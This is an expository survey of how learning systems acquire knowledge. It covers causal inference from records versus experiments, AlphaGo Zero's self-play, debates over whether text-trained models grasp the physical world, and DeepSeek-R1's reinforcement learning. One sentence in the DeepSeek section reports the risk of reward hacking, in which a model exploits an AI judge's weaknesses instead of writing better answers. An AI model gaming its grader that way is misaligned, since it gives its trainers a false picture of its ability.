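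In their main example, 74 per cent of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. But only 25 per cent would survive if everyone took it, and 40 per cent would if no one did. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps them but kills everybody else. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe the drug to people with that symptom, so about three-quarters of those who take it are resistant.

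A system that copied these doctors would do well, provided it had the patients' blood pressure readings. Under the doctors' choices, 44 per cent of patients survive, which is better than treating everyone or no one. A system that used the survival rates to recommend the drug to everybody would cause many deaths. Copying an expert's decisions can therefore be safer than drawing conclusions from the results, as long as the copier's situation stays the same as the expert's.

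More records of the same kind might not reveal what the drug does. In a simpler example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the patients fall into four equal groups. The last two columns give two possibilities, that the drug has no effect and that it would cure the fourth group, whose members never take it.

| Took the drug | Recovered | Would recover if everyone took it (drug has no effect) | Would recover if everyone took it (drug cures the fourth group) |
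|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No | Yes |

An observer can record only the first two columns, which are the same whether or not the drug works. Half the patients who take the drug recover, as do half of those who don't, so the drug looks useless. Giving it to everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50 per cent if the drug has no effect, but would raise the rate to 75 per cent if the drug cures the fourth group. The observer could not determine which is true even from a million such records.

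Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any system of causes and effects of the kind they study, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. They also prove that experiments almost never settle every question about what would have happened otherwise.

They stress that this does not make it impossible to learn about causes from observation, because a learner can add assumptions. In the blood pressure example, suppose an analyst knows that doctors choose the treatment only by blood pressure and chance. She can then compare patients who have the same symptom. Every treated patient with high blood pressure survives, but only 1.6 per cent of treated patients without it do. About 24 per cent of all patients have high blood pressure, so if everyone took the drug, the survival rate would be:

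0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

This is the correct answer, and she reached it without an experiment. But the survival records alone couldn't have shown how the doctors made their choices, so she had to learn that another way, perhaps by asking them.

The limit only partly applies to written language, because people write about their experiments. If the report of a randomised trial gives survival rates of 40 per cent for untreated patients and 25 per cent for treated ones, its reader learns the treatment's effect without running the trial. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, makes this point about language models, arguing that the results in a scientific paper "do not become observational if we read the paper rather ...".

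Writers also state causes directly. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models pick up causal knowledge from scientific text because the people who wrote it understood the systems they described. It cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did much better than chance at judging which of two things caused the other. The model may have memorized some of the answers, but so would a person who learned them from a textbook. A bigger limitation is that text can't contain the results of experiments no one has done.

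### Learning how to experiment from records

A learner facing a new system might still get round this if it had learned from other people how to do experiments. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether someone could become a scientist by reading about past experiments and then succeed at new ones. They divide the task into two stages. The learner first experiments by setting each variable in turn and noting what changes, then uses the results to reach a goal. The first stage is easy to copy because it is the same routine every time. Afterwards, the learner has the information it needs about the new system, and in principle it could also have learned from records how to use that information.

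The test used a simulated system of five variables, A to E. In each episode, the variables influenced one another in a new pattern. The learner could set a variable to 4 or −4 and see how the others changed, and had enough turns to try all five. It then had to make a particular variable as large as possible. It trained only by copying records of an expert program that tried every variable and then made the best choice.

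In all these records, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the learner on systems in which D was the strongest influence on E, and told it to maximise E. A learner that had only memorised which variables affect which would have ignored D. Even in the hardest version, where setting D was the best choice, the learner earned close to the highest possible reward.

It might have done this with a simpler rule. For example, if setting D to 4 raised E by 6 and setting C to 4 lowered E by 7, a learner that repeated its most successful experiment would set D to 4. A learner with a slightly better rule would pick C, which had the larger effect, and set it to −4. The learner's actual choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched those of either rule, or of two others based on correlations.

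The learner could also adapt its experiments. In another version, only five of ten variables mattered, and a signal showed which five. The learner tested only those five, even when it had never seen an experiment on that set.

The learner had to be able to intervene during testing to perform well. When the researchers removed the experimental stage from both training and testing, performance fell sharply, even on the kinds of system that appeared in training. Letting the learner watch the variables change by themselves helped, but it still did much worse than when it could experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem would lead us to expect this. The learner had picked up a method from other people's records, but it needed its own interventions to find out how a new system worked.

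The learner also needed varied examples. The original records covered 1,277 different patterns of influence among the five variables. With only 428 patterns, the learner did worse on new ones, and with 195 it did poorly. When trained on systems with simple proportional effects and tested on more complicated ones, it still earned over 75 per cent of the highest possible reward. All these systems were small and had no feedback loops, and the expert in the records never chose a bad experiment. Real scientific papers leave out many failed attempts, and a scientist could try far more than ten things. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that active learning can be much more effective than learning from records.

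### What explanations added

Written explanations became important when it was harder to see what the task required. In another experiment, the learner moved around a room of objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features mattered, and the learner earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in that feature. It could first use a magic wand to change an object, for example by making it the only square, and then pick it up to see whether this earned a reward. The training records included explanations, such as that shape was what mattered, and the learner had to predict these as well as the expert's actions. Learners trained without explanations did much worse.

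Explanations could also settle a question that the records left open. In one set of records, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the expert's behaviour didn't show which feature mattered. Learners whose explanations mentioned shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those whose explanations mentioned texture chose by texture. But these learners had no way to notice a false explanation, like the students who heard about an invented species without seeing any examples.

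The researchers also gave a written version of the game to Chinchilla, a model trained on text. It read four examples of an expert's experiments, in which only two of the three features ever turned out to matter, and then had to experiment in a new game in which the third feature mattered. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It did far worse when the missing feature was texture, which came last in the testing order, and the expert stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right feature. Those examples never showed anyone testing texture, or two experiments failing in a row. Chinchilla dates from 2022, so its difficulties are a poor guide to what models could do in 2026, but its successes show that even an early model could apply a method of experimenting that it knew only from text.

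Research on people suggests that choosing experiments has some value beyond seeing the results. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), adults tried to find out which objects produced an effect and by what rule. Adults who only watch the evidence often fail to discover a rule that requires two objects together, but those in the study who chose their own tests usually succeeded, and needed relatively few. Some participants instead watched another person's tests and their outcomes, and the paper suggests that exploring helps most when people's choices are closely tied to their own results. One reason may be that a person who chooses a test knows which possibility she wants to rule out, while an observer has to guess. If so, a written explanation of why someone ran each test might give observers some of the same benefit.

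### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. A version of it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in 2016. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, learned only from games against itself, and overtook the systems that had started by copying people.

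For each position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network gave every possible move a probability and estimated who would win. Before every move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, concentrating on the moves that looked best. This usually led to stronger choices than the network's initial probabilities. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent but 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations explored it, training would push the network's probability for that move towards 75 per cent. Training also pushed the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network made the next round of simulations better, and the cycle repeated.

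The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to match that. The program then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design on records of human games. It predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and played better at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. A network that learns to predict human moves has to learn people's mistakes along with their good moves, whereas training on wins and losses doesn't reward those mistakes. As with the car that could see its own past positions, accuracy in predicting the expert was a poor measure of performance at the task.

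AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves, and later abandoned some of them for new ones. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn. A sentence from a teacher helps a beginner spot a ladder, but the program had to learn the pattern from its own games.

After a longer training run of 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games. This comparison is less clear, because Master also relied on features that its programmers designed by hand. But it suggests that starting from human games gave no lasting advantage in Go.

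Several features of Go made this possible. The program had the exact rules, so it could work out the result of any sequence of moves without playing it on a real board. The rules also determine the winner of every finished game, so nobody had to judge whether the program had done well. Both players can see the whole board, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so the program could learn by playing itself. This always gave it an opponent of its own strength, and losing did no harm. Silver and colleagues note that their approach applies most directly to games of this kind.

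The program did depend on people for the rules of Go. Because those rules describe the game completely and correctly, it could produce as much experience as it needed, much as the exact rules of a video game let Colas and colleagues' model rehearse its moves before playing. Nobody has a description like that of how a new drug will affect the body or what pedestrians will do on a busy street. A learner in those settings has to rely on records, run slow and sometimes dangerous trials, or practise in a simulation that may be wrong.

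## What systems trained on text grasp of the physical world (2020–2026)

People have written a great deal about coconuts, bears and bicycles, though nobody can write rules for them as exact as those of Go. Since 2020, researchers have argued about how much a text-trained model can learn about the physical world from such writing, and some have tried to measure it.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that systems trained on text grasp little of the physical world in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They call the observable part of language, such as sounds or marks on a page, its form. A speaker uses form to convey an intention, which is usually about something outside language. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention it can convey, and understanding as working out i from e. A text-trained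 model receives an enormous number of expressions but none of the intentions, so they concluded that it could not learn which intentions go with which expressions.

In their example, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus, extremely good at finding patterns, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but over time it learns how B tends to reply to A's messages and which words appear in similar contexts. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, frames the question as whether the octopus could keep this up indefinitely without making A suspicious.

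Bender and Koller thought the octopus could manage small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks what B thinks. The octopus can't try the design, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" stand for. If it has noticed that people use these words much as they use "nail" and "mango", it might send something B used to say about nails, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A might be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.

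Finally, a bear attacks A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller argued that a useful answer would require connecting the words to real sticks and bears, so the octopus would fail. When they gave a similar question to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, the model generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

The bear example has proved a poor forecast about machines, since current models readily give sensible advice about bears. These models were also trained on far more than two islanders' messages, including advice from people who have met bears. A defender of the argument can say that such a model only passes on what others wrote, but a good guidebook does the same, and advice passed on this way would keep A just as safe.

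A more serious objection is that text contains some of the missing pairs. Bender and Koller imagined a system that learns from all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub without ever seeing one run, and argued that it could not work out what a program would do. Others pointed out that programmers also share tests, which state the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Language models turned out not to need this, because they learn to predict the tests along with everything else, and the best way to predict a stated output is to work out what the program does. Ordinary writing includes similar material, such as recipes, repair manuals and accident reports, which describe what somebody did and what happened next.

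The claim that the octopus could never recognise a coconut is also open to doubt. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2023) connected a network that processes pictures to a language model trained on text. They left both unchanged and used captioned pictures to train only a simple conversion between the two, made up of weighted sums. The language model could then describe new pictures, so it must already have organised its words in a way that roughly matched how things look. It still needed the captioned pictures, much as the reader of Harnad's Chinese dictionary needs to learn a few words from outside the dictionary.

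### Borrowed connections to the world

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around Harnad's symbol grounding problem instead of solving it, by drawing on text in which people have already connected words with the world. They compare how a person and a model get from a question to a claim about the world. A person can consult what others have written, but can also go and look. A model can only process the text, and a person then has to interpret its output.

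They call a model's answer sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is the situation of the person asking. P_AI(h) is the set of claims in the answer, and P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally careful person could have drawn from reliable sources. Any claim in P_AI(h) but not in P_human(h) counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

Suppose two people ask a model, "Is the white mushroom on my lawn safe to eat?" One has a harmless mushroom and the other a deadly one. The model receives the same words from both, so its answer is sure to be sound for both only if every claim in it would be justified in either case. It can safely say that some white mushrooms that grow on lawns are deadly, but not that this one is harmless. Someone standing on the lawn could examine the mushroom. This is a real limit, but it has little to do with whether the adviser has ever had any experience, since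 Islander B has handled coconuts and sticks all his life and couldn't see A's bear either.

### Throwing plates and talking to people

Bender and Koller wanted words to be connected with things. In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argued that a learner also needs to act and take part in social life. They described five stages, or "world scopes": a small collection of text, the whole internet, perception, physical action and social interaction. They placed most language research of the time at the second stage.

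One of their examples is the question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A system trained on internet text may learn that oranges and baseballs both roll. One also trained on images may learn that an orange squashes more easily. Only a system that has handled all three, they suggested, can learn that an orange and a baseball have a similar weight and texture, while an orange and a banana both have a peel and can be eaten. They also expected that a system trained only on videos could not tell whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee, because it had never thrown anything.

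A reader could make a good attempt at the frisbee question, though. Someone who has read that a flying disc must be stiff enough to keep its shape, heavy enough to carry and safe to catch can work out the faults of both plates. Throwing the plates would show whether this reasoning was right and how far each one flew. Such a test would matter most for an unusual plate that nobody had written about.

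Bisk and colleagues put social interaction last because they thought words get their meaning from people using them to communicate, not from the statistics of text. They also thought that training on text was reaching diminishing returns. On a test of supplying the last word of a passage, a model with about ten times as many parameters as its predecessors scored only 8 percentage points higher and still got a quarter of the answers wrong. But text-trained models improved enormously over the next six years.

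Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argued in *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022) that language itself limits what these systems can understand, because it conveys only a small, compressed part of what people know and listeners have to fill in the rest from shared experience. In their view, a model trained only on language has "skin deep" common sense.

### Passing on culture

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models cultural technologies because, like writing, printing and libraries, they help people learn what others have already found out. She set out this view with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). A child explores to find out how the world works and changes her mind when something surprises her, whereas training on text rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true.

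Suppose 70 of 100 guidebooks call the fly agaric deadly and the other 30 say it very rarely kills. A model trained to predict these guidebooks does best by giving "deadly" a probability of 70 per cent, whatever the mushroom does to people. It might learn which guidebooks are right if it is also trained on medical records, but favouring the correct claim would not help it predict the guidebooks.

Yiu and her colleagues tested whether models could find new uses for familiar things. In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a stove or a teapot with a round base. The ruler is the object most closely associated with a compass, but only the teapot works. Across such problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 per cent of the time and adults about 95 per cent, while the language models' rates ranged from about 8 to 75 per cent. The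 best models did about as well as people when asked only which objects belonged together.

The result fits Gopnik's view, but it doesn't show that a system can't learn to innovate from text. The best model's performance was close to the children's, and all the models date from 2023 or earlier. Her argument about training is stronger, since learning to predict a mistake doesn't correct it. That argument applies less to newer models, because engineers now also reward them for correct answers and successful actions.

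### Thinkers without senses

Some critics go further and say that a system without senses can't think at all. Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out their argument like this:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. Therefore, language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers rejects the second premise. He calls the claim behind it the sense-thought thesis, which holds that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. A single possible exception would refute the thesis, and he proposes a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental images.

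The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna had imagined a similar case, in which a man comes into existence fully grown, floating in space with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, so that he feels nothing. Avicenna thought the man would still be certain that he existed. But the man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, so he isn't quite a pure thinker. Chalmers also imagines an AI system with no inputs that thinks about arithmetic, and perhaps proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

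We seem to be able to conceive of a pure thinker, a being that thinks without sensing, without contradiction. Chalmers argues that this is a good reason to think such a being is possible, unless something undermines the inference. The most important challenge would be a discovery that thinking has a hidden nature that involves sensing. He considers five theories that might support this challenge, and distinguishes a weak version of each, which applies to some thoughts, from a strong version, which applies to all of them. Only the strong version would rule out pure thinkers.

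| Theory | What the strong version says about all thought | Chalmers's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Its concepts consist partly of sensory experience or imagery | Plausible for "red", but not for "two" |
| Externalism | It depends partly on links with the thinker's surroundings | Plausible for thoughts about water, but not for "two plus two is four" |
| Extended mind | It takes place partly in tools such as notebooks | The usual argument for the theory assumes that some thinking happens without tools |
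| Embodied mind | It consists partly of bodily processes | Recent reviews favour the weak version |
| Enactive mind | It consists partly of physical movement | Arithmetic may need mental action, but hardly bodily action |

If someone insists that only processes like those in human brains count as thinking, Chalmers suggests calling the machine's version "schminking". He argues that a machine that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks.

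He accepts that a pure thinker couldn't fully understand redness, pain or loudness, or know how to ride a bicycle. It could understand space as mathematics, but probably not as people perceive it. It also couldn't think of a particular thing in front of it as "that one".

Reading and writing would remove some of these limits. A pure thinker that received sentences about Barack Obama could start to think about him, as newspaper readers do, because the use of his name traces back through other people to him. By the same reasoning, the octopus could think about coconuts. It would understand "red" only as Jackson's Mary does before she leaves her room, without having seen the color.

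The argument depends on a disputed step from what we can conceive to what is possible. It also addresses only whether a thinker without senses could exist, not whether one could learn to think, since Avicenna's man comes into existence already able to reason. Chalmers considers it very likely that a human born with no senses would never develop thought. This matters less for language models because they receive text as input, and he allows that text might count as a kind of sense. He concludes that a lack of human-like senses doesn't by itself prevent a system from thinking, but he does not argue that language models do think.

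### Colour in the statistics of words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether language models pick up the structure of colour from text. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the distances between the lists for colour words with the distances between those colours on a standard colour chart, where colours that look alike to people are close together. The two sets of distances matched better than chance would explain, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

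In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples that paired colour names with the numerical codes computers use for colours. The largest version could then name colours that weren't among the examples. It could do something similar with directions such as "left" and "right" in small worlds written out as text.

These experiments showed that text preserves some of the structure of perception. One might have expected this, because blind adults describe the same colour wheel as sighted people. But colour is an easy case, because it has only a few dimensions and people talk about it a lot.

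### Rating 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much wider range of words, using two large collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people rated words for seven qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they were. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experienced things through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body. The two collections shared 4,442 words.

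The researchers gave almost the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. The OpenAI models generated objections that they couldn't experience the words because they had no bodies, so the researchers instead asked how strongly humans experience them.

For each quality, they compared how well a model agreed with individuals with how well individuals agreed with each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model agreed less well.

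| Kind of quality | GPT-4 | The other three models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a particular sense or movement | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Matching how well one person's ratings agree with another's is an easier standard than it looks, because individual people are inconsistent. Suppose half the variation in each person's ratings reflects a view everyone shares and the other half is personal. Two people's ratings will then have a correlation of 0.5, while a rater who always gave the shared view would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with each of them. GPT-4 could therefore reach 0.5 and still be some way from the shared view.

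Xu and colleagues also compared words using all the ratings of one kind together. Pasta and roses both smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles in taste and appearance. If people rate pasta 3 for smell and 5 for taste, noodles 2 and 5, and roses 5 and 0, then treating the ratings as coordinates puts pasta 1 unit from noodles and 5.4 from roses, and noodles 5.8 from roses. If a model's ratings also put pasta closest to noodles, but put roses nearer to noodles than to pasta, the model has ranked one of the three distances correctly and swapped the other two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. With thousands of words, this method compares millions of distances.

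By this measure too, the models resembled people most on qualities not tied to the senses or movement. The OpenAI models did slightly worse on sensory qualities and much worse on those tied to movement, while the Google models did much worse on both.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the qualities that human ratings link most closely with sight. The strength of this link accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The models' ratings for touch also improved, although neither GPT-4 nor Gemini had any experience of touch.

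These models differ in many ways besides learning from images, however. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later model that takes only text, and it did about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 may have benefited indirectly from images if its training data included text generated by models trained on them. But its result makes it harder to attribute GPT-4's advantage mainly to images.

### Words, or what people choose to write

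Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely describe their movements, so a model has little to learn from. Or understanding movement may depend more on having a body, in a way that words can't replace. Bisk and colleagues had made the first point more generally. People tend not to write down what they assume others also see and hear, which is called reporting bias. Someone who writes "I opened the door" has no reason to add that she used her hand.

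The two explanations lead to different predictions. If people just don't write enough about movement, a model should improve when given the missing information in words. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) supplied it by training GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of 2,358 words for the same six senses and five kinds of movement. This made 25,938 questions and answers. A question might ask how strongly people experience an apple by seeing it, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then tested the model on 1,572 other words.

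The correlation between the distances separating words in the model's ratings and those in people's ratings rose from 0.19 before this training to 0.72 after it. For "shouter", the model's ratings were rather flat at first, but after training they were high for hearing and mouth movements, as people's are.

The improvement carried over between languages. Training on Dutch ratings raised the figure for English words to 0.58, and training on English ratings raised the figure for Dutch words from 0.13 to 0.64. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved the model's ratings of movement for English words, raising the correlation from 0.11 to 0.35.

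The researchers also trained a copy of the model on multiple-choice questions about what things look, sound, feel, taste and smell like. This improved its word ratings much less than training on ratings did. It did no better than the original model on five of the eleven senses and movements. For touch, its correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 for the copy trained on English ratings. These results don't show whether training on ratings would help a model answer the questions.

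The first result suggests that much of the gap comes from what people usually write. Typed numbers were enough to close most of it, and the model could apply what it learned to words whose ratings it had never seen. But those numbers came from people who had seen apples and used their hands, so the model still relied on reports of their experience. It may also have mainly learned how to answer a particular kind of question, since what it learned from the questions transferred poorly.

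GPT-4o mini can process images, yet its original ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. It may have interpreted the question differently, since it probably had some information about which things people see.

Chalmers gives a more general reason to doubt that the limit lies in words themselves. A digital picture is a list of numbers, which someone could write out as text. He argues that a powerful enough model given that text should do about as well on written questions as one given the picture directly. Someone could likewise write down the angle of every joint and the force of every muscle as a person rides a bicycle. But such a text would be a recording of experience, unlike the descriptions people give each other. Whether a machine can learn from such recordings is therefore a separate question from what it can learn from ordinary language.

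### Sensory ratings in newer models

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer models, including some of the best available early in 2026. In one experiment, the models rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to 14 qualities, such as colour, taste, emotion and time. The best model's average correlation with human ratings was 0.76, compared with the roughly 0.87 that the researchers estimated for two separate groups of people.

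The table shows some of the correlations with human ratings. Only one of the 14 qualities was about movement.

| Model | Senses | Movement | Feelings, values and thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1, large version | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1, small version | −0.16 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
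| Gemma 3, medium version | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 8B, text only | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, text and images | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The weakness that Xu and colleagues found in sensory ratings has therefore largely disappeared from the leading models. Images can't be the whole explanation, because the text-only version of Qwen3 8B did far better on the sensory ratings than the version that also learned from images, although the two may differ in other ways. Size seems to matter more, since the large version of Llama 3.1 did much better than the small one. Some models' training data may also have included the human ratings, which researchers had published years earlier.

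Models still score poorly on movement, and surprisingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse than Gemma 3, a much smaller model from the same company. A plausible explanation is that Gemini interprets "I relate this word to" movement differently from most people, since the larger model is unlikely to have learned less about which things involve movement. If so, some of the low movement scores in earlier studies may also reflect how models interpret the question.

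### What comes to mind

Chlapanis and colleagues found a much larger difference when the models could answer freely. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for the first four things that came to mind. Helped by another language model, they sorted the answers into four groups. For "sympathy", "hug" counts as something people sense or do, "friends" as social, "joy" as a feeling or other inner state, and "sun" as a verbal association.

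Inner states made up 33 per cent of people's answers, and verbal associations 26 per cent. For GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, inner states made up 8 to 14 per cent and verbal associations 45 to 48 per cent.

The researchers also checked whether models and people gave each kind of answer to the same words. If people mention feelings more often for "grief" than for "theory", a human-like model should too. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Bigger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

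Part of this gap may come from translation, because the people were German speakers responding to German words, while the models worked in English. But the results were similar in a second experiment that used only English. The best correlation for abstract words was 0.37, compared with 0.92 between people. The models were closer to people on concrete words, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.53, but still far below 0.92.

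A fairer comparison of the two tasks uses only the 93 words that appeared in both. For these words, the models averaged 78 per cent of the highest correlation that could be expected in the rating task, but only 32 per cent when they answered freely. Evidently, the models can identify a word's link to emotion when prompted, but their free answers don't include emotions the way people's do.

The researchers tried several ways to make the models' answers more like people's. Asking for 8 or 12 answers instead of 4 made little difference. Telling the models to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude's correlation from 0.27 to 0.34. Asking them to draw on their own memories of each thing made the answers of all three models tested less like people's, perhaps because the models had no such memories.

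Some of the difference seems to come from the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. When the researchers tested two models before and after this training, the earlier versions were closer to people (for Qwen3 8B, 0.45 before and 0.36 after). The earlier versions still gave far more verbal associations than people did, so this training is not the only cause.

The models also seem to contain information about emotion and the senses. In two versions of Gemma 3, the researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked human ratings of these qualities, often with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. When they strengthened the pattern most closely linked to social life in the smaller version, the share of social answers rose by about 15 percentage points.

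The free answers therefore show how models usually respond, but they are weaker evidence of what models have learned. A botanist asked what a flower brings to mind might say "stamen" even though she has smelled many flowers. But for someone who wants a model to write a novel or comfort a friend, what it mentions unprompted may matter more than what it can say when asked.

### What ratings leave untested

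A model whose ratings match people's has learned which words people connect with which experiences. This knowledge of facts and relations is more than many critics expected in 2020. It doesn't show that the model has had any of the experiences, just as blind people's knowledge of colour doesn't show that they have seen it.

Chalmers (2023), in his slides for a public debate, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, distinguishes behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding. Ratings are evidence about only a narrow part of the first. Chalmers thinks that beyond these two senses, whether models "really" understand eventually becomes a question about what the word means.

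Poor ratings also don't prove that a model can't reason about the physical world. Its rating of "hammer" for hand movements, whether a 3 or a 5, has little to do with whether it can work out that a heavy shoe would drive in a tent peg. A better test of its grasp of objects would give it new physical problems with known outcomes, like the compass and teapot problems, and compare its answers with those of people who had handled the objects and people who had only read about them.

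Written answers can't show whether a machine could ride a bicycle, but Chalmers notes that engineers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt text-trained models to control a body, with only brief further training. If that is right, training on text gives a machine a useful start on physical skills, though it still needs some practice or recordings of movement.

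## Practice added to, or put in place of, human records (2022–2026)

### Marking a model's own answers

Engineers can let a text-trained model practise without a body by giving it written problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes a solution, the program checks it, and training makes successful solutions more likely. This is reinforcement learning, although a mistake leads only to a low mark.

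*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, first trained to predict text from web pages and e-books. The model then practised on problems in mathematics, programming and logic without first seeing any solutions to copy. During this practice, the average score of the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent, well above the human average. It reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question.

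For each practice question, the model wrote 16 answers. A correct one earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, leaving aside a small complication about layout. The method then compared each reward, r, with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a bigger effect. The model went through 10,400 rounds of 32 questions with 16 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers.

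Although nobody told the model how to reason, its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative methods. It also sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution, which made the solution hard to read but didn't affect its score.

R1-Zero still depended heavily on human writing. DeepSeek reports that the text used for its initial training included plenty of mathematics and code, along with some answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted online. This training let R1-Zero produce plausible attempts from the start of its practice. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, but a language model that began with random words would almost never solve an equation, so it would have few successes, if any, to learn from.

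DeepSeek then made a more readable model, DeepSeek-R1, by alternating between examples and practice.

| Version | Training after the original text | Mathematics competition | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Practice only | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1, first stage | Thousands of examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| R1, second stage | The same examples, then practice | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| R1, final version | More examples and more practice | 79.8% | 83.3% |

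Examples alone made the model much better at mathematics, and practice improved it further. The first round of examples improved its ability to follow instructions much more than the later practice did.

The method needs a reliable way to mark answers. No program can check whether an essay is good, so for general requests DeepSeek used other models as judges. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead to reward hacking, in which the model exploits the judge's weaknesses instead of writing better answers.

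### New abilities or better choices

A student who scores higher after practising may have learned new methods, or may just choose better among those she already knew. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to tell which of these happens in language models by giving them many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If practice creates abilities, a model that has practised should solve problems that the original can't solve even in hundreds of attempts.

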